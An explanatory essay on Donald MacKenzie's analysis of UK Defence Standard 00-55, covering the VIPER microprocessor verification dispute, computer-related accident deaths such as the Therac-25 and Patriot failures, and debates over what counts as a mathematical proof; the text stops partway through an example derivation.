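# Donald MacKenzie on Defence Standard 00-55 and mathematical proof in software safety

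## What did Defence Standard 00-55 require, and why?

Defence Standard 00-55 was a set of rules for software in British military equipment. The UK Ministry of Defence issued it as an interim standard in April 1991. It covered safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure could kill or injure people, and required suppliers to provide a mathematical proof that the program met its specification. Few suppliers had ever produced such a proof.

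Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh who studied how engineers and mathematicians come to accept claims about technology, began writing about the standard's demand for mathematical proof in 1991. He welcomed the demand but warned that "proof" has more than one meaning, and that a proof establishes less about safety than buyers and regulators may think.

### Specification and proof

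A specification is a statement of what a system must do. Suppose that a boiler has two temperature sensors, and that a small program must pass the higher of the two readings to an alarm. Call the readings x and y, and the program's output m. In English the specification is "m is the higher of x and y". A formal specification puts the same thing in a mathematical notation, here as three conditions:

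m ≥ x, m ≥ y, and (m = x or m = y)

The program needs one line, in which ":=" means "takes the value of":

if x ≥ y then m := x else m := y

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program correctly implements its specification. Only two cases are possible here. If x ≥ y, the program sets m to x, so m ≥ x because the two are equal, m ≥ y because x ≥ y, and m = x. If x < y, the program sets m to y, so m ≥ x because y is larger, m ≥ y because the two are equal, and m = y. The program therefore meets the specification for every pair of readings, and computer scientists call it correct. They use the term "formal methods" for all the mathematical notations and reasoning used to specify, design and check computer systems.

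"Correct" here means only that the program meets the stated conditions. Without the third condition, a program that always outputs a million degrees would be correct, though the alarm would ring constantly. Even with all three, the program would still be correct if both sensors failed and read cold while the boiler overheated.

Williams (1992) recounts an early test of the F-16 fighter in *Formal Methods in the Development of Safety Critical Software Systems*, a report for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. While the aircraft was still on the ground, the pilot gave the command to retract the wheels, and the computer retracted them. Williams argues that the developers could have prevented the damage by verifying that the aircraft could never be in the states "weight on wheels" and "landing gear up" at the same time.

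Williams also retells an often-repeated anecdote about a hotel-booking program for academic conferences. Its developers had specified it in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. By reasoning from the specification, they discovered that the program would put unmarried people of opposite sexes in a shared room, and they could then ask the customers what they wanted. The developers benefited from writing the requirements in mathematics and working out the consequences, without verifying any code. This takes far less work than proving a program correct, and much of the later quarrel over 00-55 was about the difference between the two.

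### Why testing was not enough

The obvious alternative to proof is testing, but even a simple program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. If each boiler reading is a 32-bit number, there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. A real control system has even more combinations to test because, unlike the boiler program, it has memory. Its response depends on its internal state as well as its inputs, and that state depends on everything that has happened to it so far.

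Testers therefore try a sample and assume that the untried cases behave like their neighbours. This is reasonable for a steel beam but much less so for software, where one wrong character can cause a failure in one case and leave a million others unaffected. In *Safety Management*, an insider's account from the ministry's Sea Systems Controllerate, Geary (1991) called software "ultrasensitive to apparently minor deviations". Two decades earlier, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had concluded that testing can show that a program contains bugs but not that it contains none.

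Backup computers do not solve the problem either. Engineers often install crucial equipment in triplicate, so that two working units can outvote a broken one. This protects against component failure, since three components seldom burn out together. But three identical computers running the same program share all its design errors, and will make the same mistake at the same moment.

Instead of seeking certainty, one could measure a failure rate by running the software on realistic inputs and counting how often it fails. Williams points out that this requires a fair number of failures, and that software built with great care may fail too seldom to supply them. The estimate also depends on what the testers expect normal use to be, whereas dangerous failures tend to come from events that nobody foresaw. Barroca and McDermid, two computer scientists at the University of York, likewise treated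 it as generally accepted in *Formal Methods* that nobody could measure reliability at the levels that safety-critical systems require.

### From the Orange Book to the interim standard

The US Department of Defense was the first government body to turn this argument into a rule, though it was trying to protect secrets rather than lives. In 1983 it published criteria, known as the Orange Book, for computers that hold information critical to national security. To reach the highest class, A1 or "Verified Design", a supplier had to prove mathematically that the system's design conformed to a formal model of security.

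In Britain, the demand for mathematical proof concerned safety. In a 1986 report, the Advisory Council for Applied Research and Development, which advised the Cabinet Office, suggested that proof should eventually become mandatory for any system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths. Geary says this report prompted the ministry's work on software safety. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991), a study from MacKenzie's university, says the standards began to take shape inside the ministry in the early 1980s. Both accounts can be right if the report gave public support to work that officials had already begun. This seems likely, because ministry researchers were by then designing VIPER, a microprocessor that would go on sale with a claim of mathematical proof.

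Geary argued for acting before any disaster occurred. Engineers had developed safety rules for explosives or pressure vessels by learning from accidents, and the technology stayed the same long enough for those rules to be useful. Software-based systems changed too fast for that, and their inner workings could not be inspected the way a linkage or a valve can. The ministry therefore wanted a "proactive measure", in Geary's phrase, against flaws in specification and design.

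Members of Parliament asked about the standard before anyone outside the ministry had seen an official draft. On 11 April 1989, Mr Bermingham asked whether formal methods would be compulsory, and Mr Sainsbury replied for the ministry that consultation would settle how far they would be (Hansard, 1989). On 28 April, Mr Morley was concerned that firms might be bound by two conflicting sets of rules, because the International Electrotechnical Commission was preparing a standard for civilian industry (Hansard, 1989). Sainsbury answered that the ministry preferred international standards where suitable ones existed, but that there were none for defence software and the international work had started after the ministry's own. Officials were talking to the British members of the international working group to keep the two texts close. Sainsbury again referred to the consultation when asked whether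 industry would have to obey both standards.

The draft came out the next month. It required formal specification and formal verification of safety-critical software, and listed the approved notations and systems. Williams gives all eight: VDM, OBJ, Z, HOL, CCS, CSP, temporal logic and LOTOS. Several defence companies tried to persuade the Ministry of Defence to withdraw the draft. The ministry kept the requirement but dropped the list, and issued the interim standard on 5 April 1991, according to the cover of its successor, *Def Stan 00-55* (1997).

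### What the 1991 text required

The Ministry of Defence's *DEF STAN 00-55* (1991) applied to all software labelled "safety critical" in defence equipment. It also applied to the tools used to develop, test and maintain that software, if hazard analysis showed that the tools were themselves safety-critical. Its requirements covered only the software, not the safety of the whole system.

The ministry wrote a companion standard on hazard analysis, Interim Defence Standard 00-56, for deciding which software was safety-critical. Geary, who describes how it was written, insists that software is only a component and that danger is a property of the system around it. Analysts were to start from the whole system in its operational setting, work downwards, and identify the parts on which lives depended. This was awkward for military equipment because, while a civil system can usually "fail safe" by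 switching itself off, a ship's anti-missile gun that switches itself off during an attack puts the whole crew at risk. After trials of the first draft of 00-56 on live projects, its drafters added provision for weighing the hazards a system causes against the hostile acts it is meant to stop.

For safety-critical software, the 1991 text required a series of documents, each checked against the one before. In Williams's account, written a year later, developers wrote the specification in both English and a formal notation, and compared the two by building a prototype or by "animation", which means executing the specification to watch how it behaves. They also wrote the design in a formal notation, verified it against the formal specification, and then verified the code against the design. For both verifications they could offer a Formal Proof, in which every step follows by explicit rules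 of logic, or a Rigorous Argument of the kind mathematicians publish, which the ministry ranked lower. They had to produce the working version with an approved and validated compiler (the program that translates source code into instructions the machine can execute).

The standard kept the older safeguards alongside proof. Its guidance volume, the Ministry of Defence's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/1(1991)* (1991), follows a section on formal arguments with one on dynamic testing, which is testing by running the program. Other sections cover staff quality, safety reviews, a log of safety records and the use of existing software. Static analysis, which examines a program's text for faults without running it, was part of the same campaign, and the ministry's certification agencies were adopting it at the time.

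The standard also separated the people who wrote the software from those who checked it. The guidance treats the design team, the verification and validation team and an independent safety auditor under separate headings, and Williams confirms that the ministry required both the safety assessment and the verification to be independent. The reasoning, as in financial audit, is that people are badly placed to notice what they overlooked in their own work.

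The interim standard mandated formal specification but was less strict about proof. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, told a workshop of Z users that it "mandates the use of formal methods" in a large and influential sector of British industry. However, a supplier could offer a Rigorous Argument, and the standard contained a procedure for granting exceptions to its strictest demands. MacKenzie read the text as pointing clearly to the desirability of fully formal proof for the most crucial applications, but thought nobody could yet tell how far industry would change its habits. The standard still went well beyond IEC 880, the 1986 international standard for software in nuclear power stations, which noted only that a formal specification language "may be a help". IEC 880 relied mainly on testing and left proofs of correctness as an optional supplement.

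### The quarrel over the mandate

Tierney found that the two standards, and 00-55 above all, had become a forum for the "fears and aspirations" of British safety-software engineers, who disagreed largely about the role the ministry had given formal methods. The mandate meant that companies would have to retrain staff and price work they had never done before, while the researchers and small consultancies that had developed these methods would have a guaranteed market.

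In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, Amey (2004) recalled industry's hostility at the launch of the interim standard at the ministry's radar research establishment in Malvern. Industry representatives "queued up to explain that it wouldn't work" and, according to Amey, proposed no alternative. Amey suspected that some of the opposition came from programmers protecting their status. On this theory, firms with unreliable methods depend on a few exceptionally gifted programmers, and managers ask those same programmers for advice about new methods, which they are unlikely to recommend if the methods would make them less special. Amey offered no evidence for the theory, and had an interest in the matter, writing thirteen years after the event as an employee of Praxis, a company whose business depended on formal methods. Industry also had better arguments against the standard than the ones Amey described.

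Cost was the main difficulty. Williams reports that a series of studies funded by the ministry found proofs of correctness expensive, and the techniques perhaps not mature enough for large systems. Proving only the critical parts did not easily solve the problem, because it is risky to infer the properties of a whole system from proofs about its parts. The methods were weakest on timing and on concurrent programs, which do several things at once, as most control systems do. Williams cites one estimate that verifying a concurrent program in a real programming language was as much as ten years away. The standard's testing requirements also posed difficulties. Ould (1991), in *Testing*, compared them with what was then possible and ended by challenging the developers of methods and tools.

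Supporters could cite projects that had used formal methods. Engineers at Rolls-Royce and Associates used a formal specification for nuclear reactor protection software and reported no increase in cost or development time, because the extra effort at the start reduced rework at the end. They also estimated that formal methods could have eliminated up to 75% of the errors found after integration. IBM specified about 39,000 lines of a large commercial product in Z and estimated a 9% saving over its usual methods.

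The results Williams collects are estimates by the people who had done the work, and they support the requirement for formal specification much better than the requirement for proof. IBM's figure comes from code on which it carried out no proofs. Rolls-Royce did some proofs, but traced most of the late changes in its design to mistakes and ambiguities in the specification. A company that accepted all these reports could reasonably conclude that it should write formal specifications but not do proofs. Williams came close to saying so, judging that proofs of correctness might not be mature enough to put into a safety standard.

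Barroca and McDermid, who thought formal methods "both over-sold and under-used", would not go quite that far. They held that full formal verification gave very great confidence that a program matched its specification, but was so expensive that it was worth using only where the consequences of failure would be very serious, as in a safety-critical system. For most large projects, they expected rigorous but less detailed arguments to be the better choice, because these delivered much of the benefit for much less money. They also observed that engineers can usually be more confident that a design fits its specification than that the specification is right, so the most expensive technique in the standard addresses the smaller of the two uncertainties. In April 1992, a year after the interim standard came out, Williams still could not tell whether the ministry's cost studies would lead it to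 change the text.

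## How much can a proof tell a regulator about safety?

Industry's main complaint about 00-55 was that proofs cost too much. MacKenzie asked what the ministry would learn from a proof once a supplier had paid for one. To answer this, he examined the history of VIPER, a microprocessor that the ministry's own researchers had designed to be provably correct, and a count of deaths in accidents involving computers.

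### The chain from A to D

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed VIPER at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, the ministry's laboratory in Malvern. They distrusted ordinary microprocessors because manufacturers sometimes changed a design without changing the part number, so two chips with the same number could behave differently. They kept VIPER's design simple and made it halt when it detected an error, such as an illegal instruction.

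The team described the chip at four levels, each more detailed than the one before. For an instruction to add two numbers, Level A, the top-level specification, states only what the registers and memory will contain once VIPER has carried it out. Level B, the "major-state machine", breaks the instruction into phases, such as fetching it from memory and doing the arithmetic. Level C, the "block model", shows the chip's main components, including the arithmetic unit, and how information passes between them. Level D describes the individual logic gates in enough detail to control the equipment that makes the masks for manufacturing the chip. If D correctly implements C, C implements B, and B implements A, then the gates do what the top-level specification requires.

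Cullyer took three weeks to prove by hand that B implements A. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge then repeated the proof with HOL, a theorem prover (a program that constructs or checks formal proofs). Because HOL makes every logical step explicit, the work took six person-months and the proof contained more than a million inferences.

The extra labour exposed mistakes that Cullyer had missed. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) states that level B had VIPER checking the legality of the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. Cullyer's hand proof was therefore invalid. The chips did not have this fault, because level B existed only to make the proof easier and nobody had built anything from it, so the machine proof corrected only a document. It also did not check VIPER's arithmetic, because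 both levels used the same formula for the arithmetic unit and HOL never had to work it out.

Cohn next tried to link level A directly to level C. The designers had given her the block model partly as a diagram, so translating it into logic took some guesswork. In her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines, and she derived plausible results from the faulty version before she happened to notice. By the time she stopped, her partial proof contained more than seven million inferences. She had worked out what the block model would do for each instruction, but had not proved that this always matched level A.

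Some of what remained to be proved looks trivial to a human reader. For an addition, level A keeps the lowest 32 bits of a 34-bit result, and level C keeps the lowest 32 bits of a 33-bit result. The two 32-bit values are fairly obviously the same, but HOL had no library of theorems about bit strings to prove it with. In *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, Cohn (1988) reported that the proof was partially complete and cautioned readers about the word "verification".

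For the last link, from C to D, Pygott used a form of simulation called "intelligent exhaustion". An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever the other input is, so a single test can cover both cases. Enough well-chosen tests are as good as trying every input. Pygott's team ran more than 6,000 tests but never proved that these covered every case. The team also tested the 32-bit arithmetic unit only in four-bit slices. The project's retrospective, *VIPER project*, traced most of the problems to the places where one notation met another.

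### Two gaps that no proof can close

Even a finished chain of proofs would not have reached the designer's intention at one end or the physical chip at the other. Cohn argued in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that neither is the kind of thing one can prove anything about. Logic applies only to descriptions, and it cannot establish that the descriptions are accurate.

At the top level, what the designers want can differ from what they write in the specification. VIPER had a reset function, and it stopped if the memory took too long to respond. Level A mentioned neither of these safety features, so even a complete proof from A to D would not have shown whether VIPER reset safely. Brock and Hunt found that level A did not cover signed numbers either, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a VIPER program correctly added 5 and −3.

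At the lowest level, the gap is between the description of the gates and the physical chip. Chips wear out, and some are made with faults. VIPER's designers therefore arranged for two companies to make the chip by different processes. They also designed a later version to run in pairs, with each chip checking the other. In a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, Kershaw wrote that the team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into getting the design right.

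Cohn guessed that the kind of correctness she had been proving made "a relatively minor contribution" to the reliability of real systems, compared with factors such as staff training and mechanical parts. She said she was no expert on reliability, and her guess concerned the proofs of the 1980s, which dealt with quite abstract descriptions. She objected more firmly to the marketing of VIPER. One advertisement called it the first commercially available microprocessor with "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. Another claimed a proof for the gate-level design, but Cohn knew of no formal proof at or near that level.

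### VIPER on the market

Brock and Hunt, who worked for the Texas firm Computational Logic, reviewed the evidence for NASA. They concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified", although its designers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. They accepted Cohn's proof from A to B but pointed out that it did not connect to any level below B. Their firm was developing its own verified microprocessor, and they compared VIPER unfavourably with it throughout. But the verdict does not depend on a rival's word, because Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of their draft and Kershaw's foreword conceded that more remained to be done.

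By then the ministry had licensed a small company, Charter Technologies, to sell VIPER technology. In July 1990, according to a Computer Weekly article forwarded in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990), an Australian firm using VIPER to control railway crossings threatened to sue for misrepresentation. Marconi, which was making prototype chips, had no commercial orders. Charter sued the ministry in the High Court in January 1991, alleging that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, and Charter went into liquidation before a judge could hear the case.

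VIPER failed commercially partly because of the quarrel over proof, but also because the chip was too slow and simple for many uses and buyers preferred familiar chips, even ones with known bugs. Nobody had found a bug in a VIPER chip. The two sides disagreed about whether the evidence for its design amounted to a proof.

MacKenzie wrote *The Fangs of the VIPER* (1991) after the interim version of 00-55 came out. In it, he called the ministry's move towards proof "wholly praiseworthy", but wanted officials to learn from the VIPER episode instead of suppressing it. He warned that "proof" was a seductive and dangerous word, and that regulators needed to understand which arguments count as proofs, and for whom.

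Cohn's advice was easier to put into a contract. She wanted anyone who called a system "verified" to state which descriptions the proof compared, what those descriptions left out and what the proof assumed. Under that rule, Charter could have advertised that B implements A, as long as it added that the arithmetic unit was assumed to work and that resets and time-outs were left out, and few customers would have mistaken that for a guarantee of safety.

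### Counting the dead

The VIPER case shows that a proof leaves things out, but it doesn't show how often what is left out causes deaths. In *Computer-related accidental death*, MacKenzie (1994) tried to find out by collecting every known case of such a death worldwide up to the end of 1992.

MacKenzie's main source was *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann had been gathering reports of computer failures since 1976. He went through every issue and then looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation of each fatal accident. MacKenzie also asked robot manufacturers and Britain's Health and Safety Executive about deaths in factories, which newspapers often ignore.

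MacKenzie counted a death if a computer was causally important to the accident, even if it worked perfectly and its operators misunderstood it. He left out people killed by weapons working as intended. He kept most doubtful cases because a critic could easily remove them.

The list included 1,075 deaths, plus an unknown number "in the tens" from one hospital. MacKenzie gave the total as 1,100 plus or minus 1,000. The margin is a judgement, not a statistical confidence interval. A strict definition of "computer-related" could reduce the total to about 100, while unreported accidents might roughly double it.

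MacKenzie sorted the deaths by their main computer-related cause. The three largest incidents, all involving airliners, account for 816 deaths, so the table also gives the figures without them. The table omits the uncertain "tens", which belong under human-computer interaction.

| Main cause | Deaths | Share of all 1,075 | Deaths without the three largest incidents | Share of the remaining 259 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
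| Physical fault or interference | 48 | 4% | 48 | 19% |
| Software error | 30 | 3% | 30 | 12% |
| Human-computer interaction | 988 | 92% | 172 | 66% |
| Too little information | 9 | 1% | 9 | 3% |

Most of the deaths in the third row would have happened even with correct software. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly tracked the plane as climbing, but the crew, under great stress, thought it was descending to attack. The large display screen did not show changes in altitude as they happened.

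At the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary, a new planning program for radiotherapy included a correction for the distance between the machine and the patient's skin. Staff did not know this and kept making the correction by hand. From 1982 to 1991 they gave about 1,000 cancer patients too little radiation. A proof could have confirmed that the program calculated the correction properly, but the patients would still have received the wrong dose.

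MacKenzie concluded that technical faults alone had seldom caused these deaths, and that engineers needed the help of psychologists and experts on organisations. A regulator deciding how much to spend on proof would naturally infer that proof addresses about 3% of the problem.

That figure is not very reliable. It rises to 12% if three airliner accidents are left out, and 28 of the 30 software deaths come from a single missile strike. Without that strike, the share would have been 0.2%. Software errors are also harder to detect than broken parts, because they leave no trace in the wreckage, and MacKenzie suspected that they were underreported. He acknowledged that some of the accidents he had attributed to human-computer interaction might have involved undetected software faults.

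Even an accurate count of deaths would have described only the past. MacKenzie was puzzled that software had caused so few deaths when it was known to be full of errors, and he thought cautious design was almost certainly the reason. Engineers had been slow to give computers control of anything dangerous, and when they did, they added mechanical interlocks and backup systems. The death toll may therefore have been low because engineers relied so little on software, and it could rise if they came to rely on it more.

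Later evidence supports MacKenzie's general conclusion, but not his percentages. Leveson (2017), who had studied accidents for three decades, wrote in *The Therac-25* that nearly all those involving software had come from flawed requirements, and that the programs had done what their specifications required. She gave no count. If she is right, careful work on specifications might have prevented many more of these accidents than proofs that the programs met them, which would have prevented few.

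### Would a proof have caught the two software errors?

MacKenzie attributed 30 deaths to software error, two of them to a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 and 28 to the Patriot missile system. We have to infer whether a proof would have prevented these deaths by looking at how each error worked.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about a hundred times as much beam current, with a metal target and a "beam flattener" between the beam and the patient. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what went wrong at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed her mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The program took about eight seconds to set the magnets, but checked for changes only during the first part of that time. A later change reached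 the part of the program that positioned the equipment, but not the part that set the beam. The patient received the X-ray current with neither the target nor the flattener in the way. The same thing happened to another patient three weeks later, and both men died.

A formal specification could have required that the high current never flow unless the target and flattener were in place. An attempt to prove that the program met this requirement would have failed on the case of the fast typist, because a proof has to cover every possible timing. Testing was much less effective, as the manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist, who had practised, told them to type faster.

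A proof would in principle have caught the error, but at the time it probably would not have done so in practice. Somebody would first have had to write down the requirement. The program also ran several concurrent tasks that shared variables, and proof methods were still weakest on concurrent programs.

A cheaper safeguard already existed in an earlier model, the Therac-20. That machine had the same software error, but separate electrical circuits prevented the beam from turning on. Students at the University of Chicago who typed the kind of sequence that was fatal on the later model only blew fuses.

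The Patriot case depends even more on the specification. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office explained the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. In binary, one tenth has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, but the computer kept only 24 bits, which made the time wrong by about one part in a million. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 360,000 seconds, the error had grown to a third of a second, which shifted the area where the radar looked for the Scud by 687 metres.

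MacKenzie, drawing on work by Robert Skeel, added that programmers had already written a more accurate conversion but had forgotten to use it in one place. The program therefore combined times with different errors. A proof against a specification requiring the same accuracy everywhere would have failed at the missing step, exposing the mistake.

A specification that covered only the expected conditions of use might not have exposed the Patriot's fault. The designers expected the system to operate for only a few hours in one place, and it could track a Scud for about the first 20 hours of operation. Someone could have given a sound proof that it worked for eight hours. Ladkin (2015) noted in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* that the GAO had not reported whether the system's requirements set any time limit.

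The Army also had a remedy that involved no mathematics, which was to turn the system off and on again. This reset the clock and took no more than 90 seconds. Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours, but officials' warning to users mentioned only "very long run times". The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

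### The danger of feeling safe

Before the deaths in Tyler, the Therac-25's manufacturer had told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient there developed strange burns, the staff asked the manufacturer whether the machine could be responsible. The manufacturer replied that the machine could not be, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. One of the hospital's physicists later wrote that the staff had not believed a malfunction was possible after such an improvement in safety. They recorded the cause as unknown. The first overdose in Tyler came seven weeks after they wrote to the manufacturer.

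MacKenzie thought this kind of confidence was itself a hazard. He cited the "Titanic effect", the idea that the safer people believe a system to be, the more catastrophic its accidents will be. Pilots who have seen their navigation equipment work perfectly for thousands of hours may stop checking it against anything else. He also used an argument by the political scientist Gene Rochlin, who had compared the *Vincennes* with the *Sides*, a less computerised ship nearby whose crew correctly judged the Iranian airliner to be no threat. Rochlin suggested that crews who no longer have to piece information together themselves may lose some of their ability to make sense of it.

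None of the accidents on MacKenzie's list is known to have involved a formally verified system, so there is no direct evidence that a proof has this effect. But a proof of its software gives a manufacturer a new argument for leaving out an expensive interlock, and Leveson found that in 2017 manufacturers were still often replacing such hardware with software. If engineers' distrust of computers kept the death toll low, a proof that removed it could cause more deaths than it prevented. MacKenzie therefore set engineers the paradoxical task of making computer systems safer while "keeping alive the belief that they are dangerous".

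## What counts as a proof, and who decides?

The 1991 standard recognised two kinds of mathematical argument. A Formal Proof is a sequence of logical formulas, each of which is an instance of an axiom or follows from earlier formulas. A Rigorous Argument is the kind that mathematicians submit to a journal for peer review. The ministry allowed the second because writing Formal Proofs takes skilled people so much time. But it also ruled that a Rigorous Argument "is not a Formal Proof and is no substitute for it" (quoted in MacKenzie, 1993, *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof*).

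The first step in the proof of the boiler program covers the case where x ≥ y. The program sets m to x, so m ≥ x because the two are equal. That is a Rigorous Argument, and most readers would accept it immediately. In a Formal Proof, someone has to state the axiom that every number is greater than or equal to itself, apply it to get x ≥ x, and then use the rule that equals may replace equals to get m ≥ x. This is tedious to write, but a computer can check it without any information about boilers.

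MacKenzie found it notable that the ministry had defined its terms. Officials had usually asked for "proof" as if everyone knew what the word meant, as they did in the Orange Book. By ranking one kind of proof above another, the ministry had taken a side in a dispute that had divided computer scientists since 1979. MacKenzie thought that nobody had settled the dispute in principle, but that supporters of formal verification were winning it in practice because officials were writing the supporters' view into standards.

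### For and against the mechanical definition

Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who built a well-known theorem prover, defined a formal proof much as the ministry did, with fixed, "mechanical" rules for moving from one formula to the next. The idea goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert and his followers, who treated mathematical symbols as meaningless marks on paper. Its great attraction is that nobody's reputation or intuition counts. VIPER is a good argument for it, since Cullyer was satisfied with his hand proof and the mistake came out only when Cohn had to spell out every step for HOL.

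Martyn Thomas, the head of Praxis, objected to this definition when he defended VIPER after Charter's lawsuit collapsed. If only axiomatic derivations count, he wrote, then "most of mathematics is unproven and unprovable". Mathematicians rely on arguments that their colleagues read and accept, and Thomas thought that was good enough for engineers too. He also feared that reserving the word "proof" for formal derivations would oversell them.

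Thomas was right about mathematics, but his point does little to support the claim that VIPER was proved. Colleagues had read the evidence for the chip, and Brock and Hunt were not convinced. A journal referee would have been as likely as a theorem prover to reject the unproved link between the block model and the logic gates.

The idea that proof is a social process came from a 1979 paper by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. In their account, a mathematician who finds a proof explains it to colleagues, who repeat the argument, simplify it, generalise it and use the theorem in their own work. People come to trust the proof if it survives all this. Nobody does the same with the formal verification of a program, because it is too long and dull to read, let alone reuse. People can therefore accept it only "as a pure act of faith". If this is right, the ministry ranked proofs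 in the wrong order, since it preferred the kind that nobody reads.

De Millo and his colleagues were asking what gives people confidence in a theorem. One critic answered that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that its correctness is not "to be decided by a general election", which is true but does not address their question. A buyer who cannot follow a proof has to get confidence in it from someone or something else.

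Dijkstra called De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages", yet he agreed with a good part of it. He accepted that mathematicians need to communicate and that "long formal proofs are unconvincing". He wanted people to write short, elegant proofs of programs. He said that a proof reflected his understanding, and that nobody can delegate understanding to another person or to a machine. This position is appealing but hard to apply to large systems, given that Cullyer's hand proof had gone wrong even for a chip as simple as VIPER.

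The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. He called program verification a "category mistake", because a proof relates formulas to each other, while a running program is a physical process in a machine that may overheat or break. He argued that only observation can show how the machine will behave. Cohn made much the same point about VIPER a year later.

Fetzer's objection is hard to refute, but it was not a strong reason to reject 00-55, since the ministry required testing as well as proof. Brian Hayes played down the objection in *American Scientist* (2002) when reviewing *Mechanizing Proof*, MacKenzie's 2001 history of the subject. Hayes thought smaller obstacles usually stopped a proof long before the philosophical one could matter. For example, the statement x = y + 1 appears to change only x, but it also changes y if both refer to the same place in memory. Anyone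 proving the program correct must keep track of every such possibility.

Richard Clayton, a security researcher who reviewed the book in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* (Times Higher Education, 2002), compared Fetzer's critique to "philosophers dancing on pinheads". He thought the 1979 paper still matched the experience of working programmers, whose specifications and code keep changing. A proof about a program may be out of date after the next software release, whereas a mathematical theorem such as Pythagoras' stays the same however long people examine it.

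### Believing a proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians also argued about proofs that relied on computers. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. Their computer checked 1,936 map configurations, and some mathematicians doubted that a proof nobody could follow in full belonged in the literature. Appel and Haken replied that a person is more likely than a machine to make a mistake in a long, computational proof.

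Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that the doubters seemed unbothered about errors in the part of the proof done by hand. Someone had to investigate about ten thousand cases, and Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work. Paulson, a computer scientist who develops theorem provers, hopes mathematicians will use them, but says many still distrust computers.

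*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, an abstract published in 1997, proposes checking a proof with a program written by someone else, so that people need neither read the proof nor take it on faith. Finding a proof may take a large and complicated program, but checking that each line follows from earlier ones is much simpler, and several people can write checkers independently. This settles whether the derivation is valid, but whether it proves the claimed theorem is a separate question, which "has no technical answer".

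Cohn's swapped lines were a problem of this second kind. HOL's derivations were valid but described the wrong chip, and a second checker would have accepted them too. Granville (2023), in *Proof in the time of machines*, therefore wants mathematicians to understand the role of the people who enter a proof into the machine, as well as what the machine does.

The ministry's two kinds of argument may also be closer than its ruling suggests. In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) examines what he calls the standard view, that an informal proof is rigorous if someone could routinely translate it into a formal one. On this view, a Rigorous Argument is acceptable because it could be translated into a Formal Proof, even if nobody ever does so. But one cannot always tell in advance whether an argument can be translated. Cullyer's argument must have looked translatable to him, but it was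 not.

In practice the ministry also relied on social argument, though it ranked this below formal proof. *Trusting Computers Through Trusting Humans*, which includes a case study of avionics software in a military aircraft company, observes that engineers who inspect code together are imitating the way mathematicians convince one another, and that military standards contain procedures for creating this kind of trust. The 00-55 requirement for an independent safety auditor fits that description.

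### A court that never ruled

In 1987 MacKenzie and two colleagues, Eloína Peláez and James Fleck, predicted that judges might soon have to rule on "what constitutes a mathematical proof procedure". They based this on work by the historian Judith Grabiner, who had shown that nineteenth-century mathematicians such as Cauchy rejected arguments that had satisfied their eighteenth-century predecessors. The three reasoned that if standards of proof could change among mathematicians, people would disagree about them again once contracts and regulations depended on the word "proof".

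Charter sued four years later, and MacKenzie considered the prediction of litigation correct. The three had also said that a court would have to decide what a proof was, but no court did, because Charter dropped the case for financial reasons. According to an article from *The Independent* reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), the ministry had required the company to put up £75,000 towards its legal costs in case Charter lost, and Charter stopped trading on 2 May 1991.

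Even a trial might not have produced a definition of proof. Charter alleged that the ministry had negligently misrepresented the chip's potential market as well as its capabilities, so a judge could have decided much of the case on commercial grounds. On the claim of proof, the judge might have asked only what a reasonable buyer would have understood by it. The two sides may not even have disagreed about what "proof" meant, only about whether the ministry had oversold the chip. Nobody publicly challenged the formal definition before or during the lawsuit, Thomas's defence came afterwards, and the ministry's own defence was confidential.

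### Disputes over the rules of logic

MacKenzie made a second, bolder prediction in 1993. Even if everyone agreed with Boyer and Moore that a proof had to follow mechanical rules, people could still disagree about which rules to allow. He expected that as formal proofs became commercially important, companies would have an interest in attacking or defending particular proofs, and that some would end up arguing about rules of logic in court.

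One rule that he thought open to attack allows anything at all to be derived from a contradiction. Logicians call it one of the Lewis principles, after Clarence Irving Lewis. (The other is that any statement implies a tautology, meaning a statement that is true whatever the facts are.) MacKenzie's example starts from "John is a man and John is not a man" and ends with the moon being made of green cheese. The derivation takes five steps:

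1. John is a man and John is not a man. (This is the assumption.)
2. John is a man. (This is the first half of line 1.)
3. John is a man or the moon is made of green cheese. (If a statement is true, so is that statement "or" anything else.)
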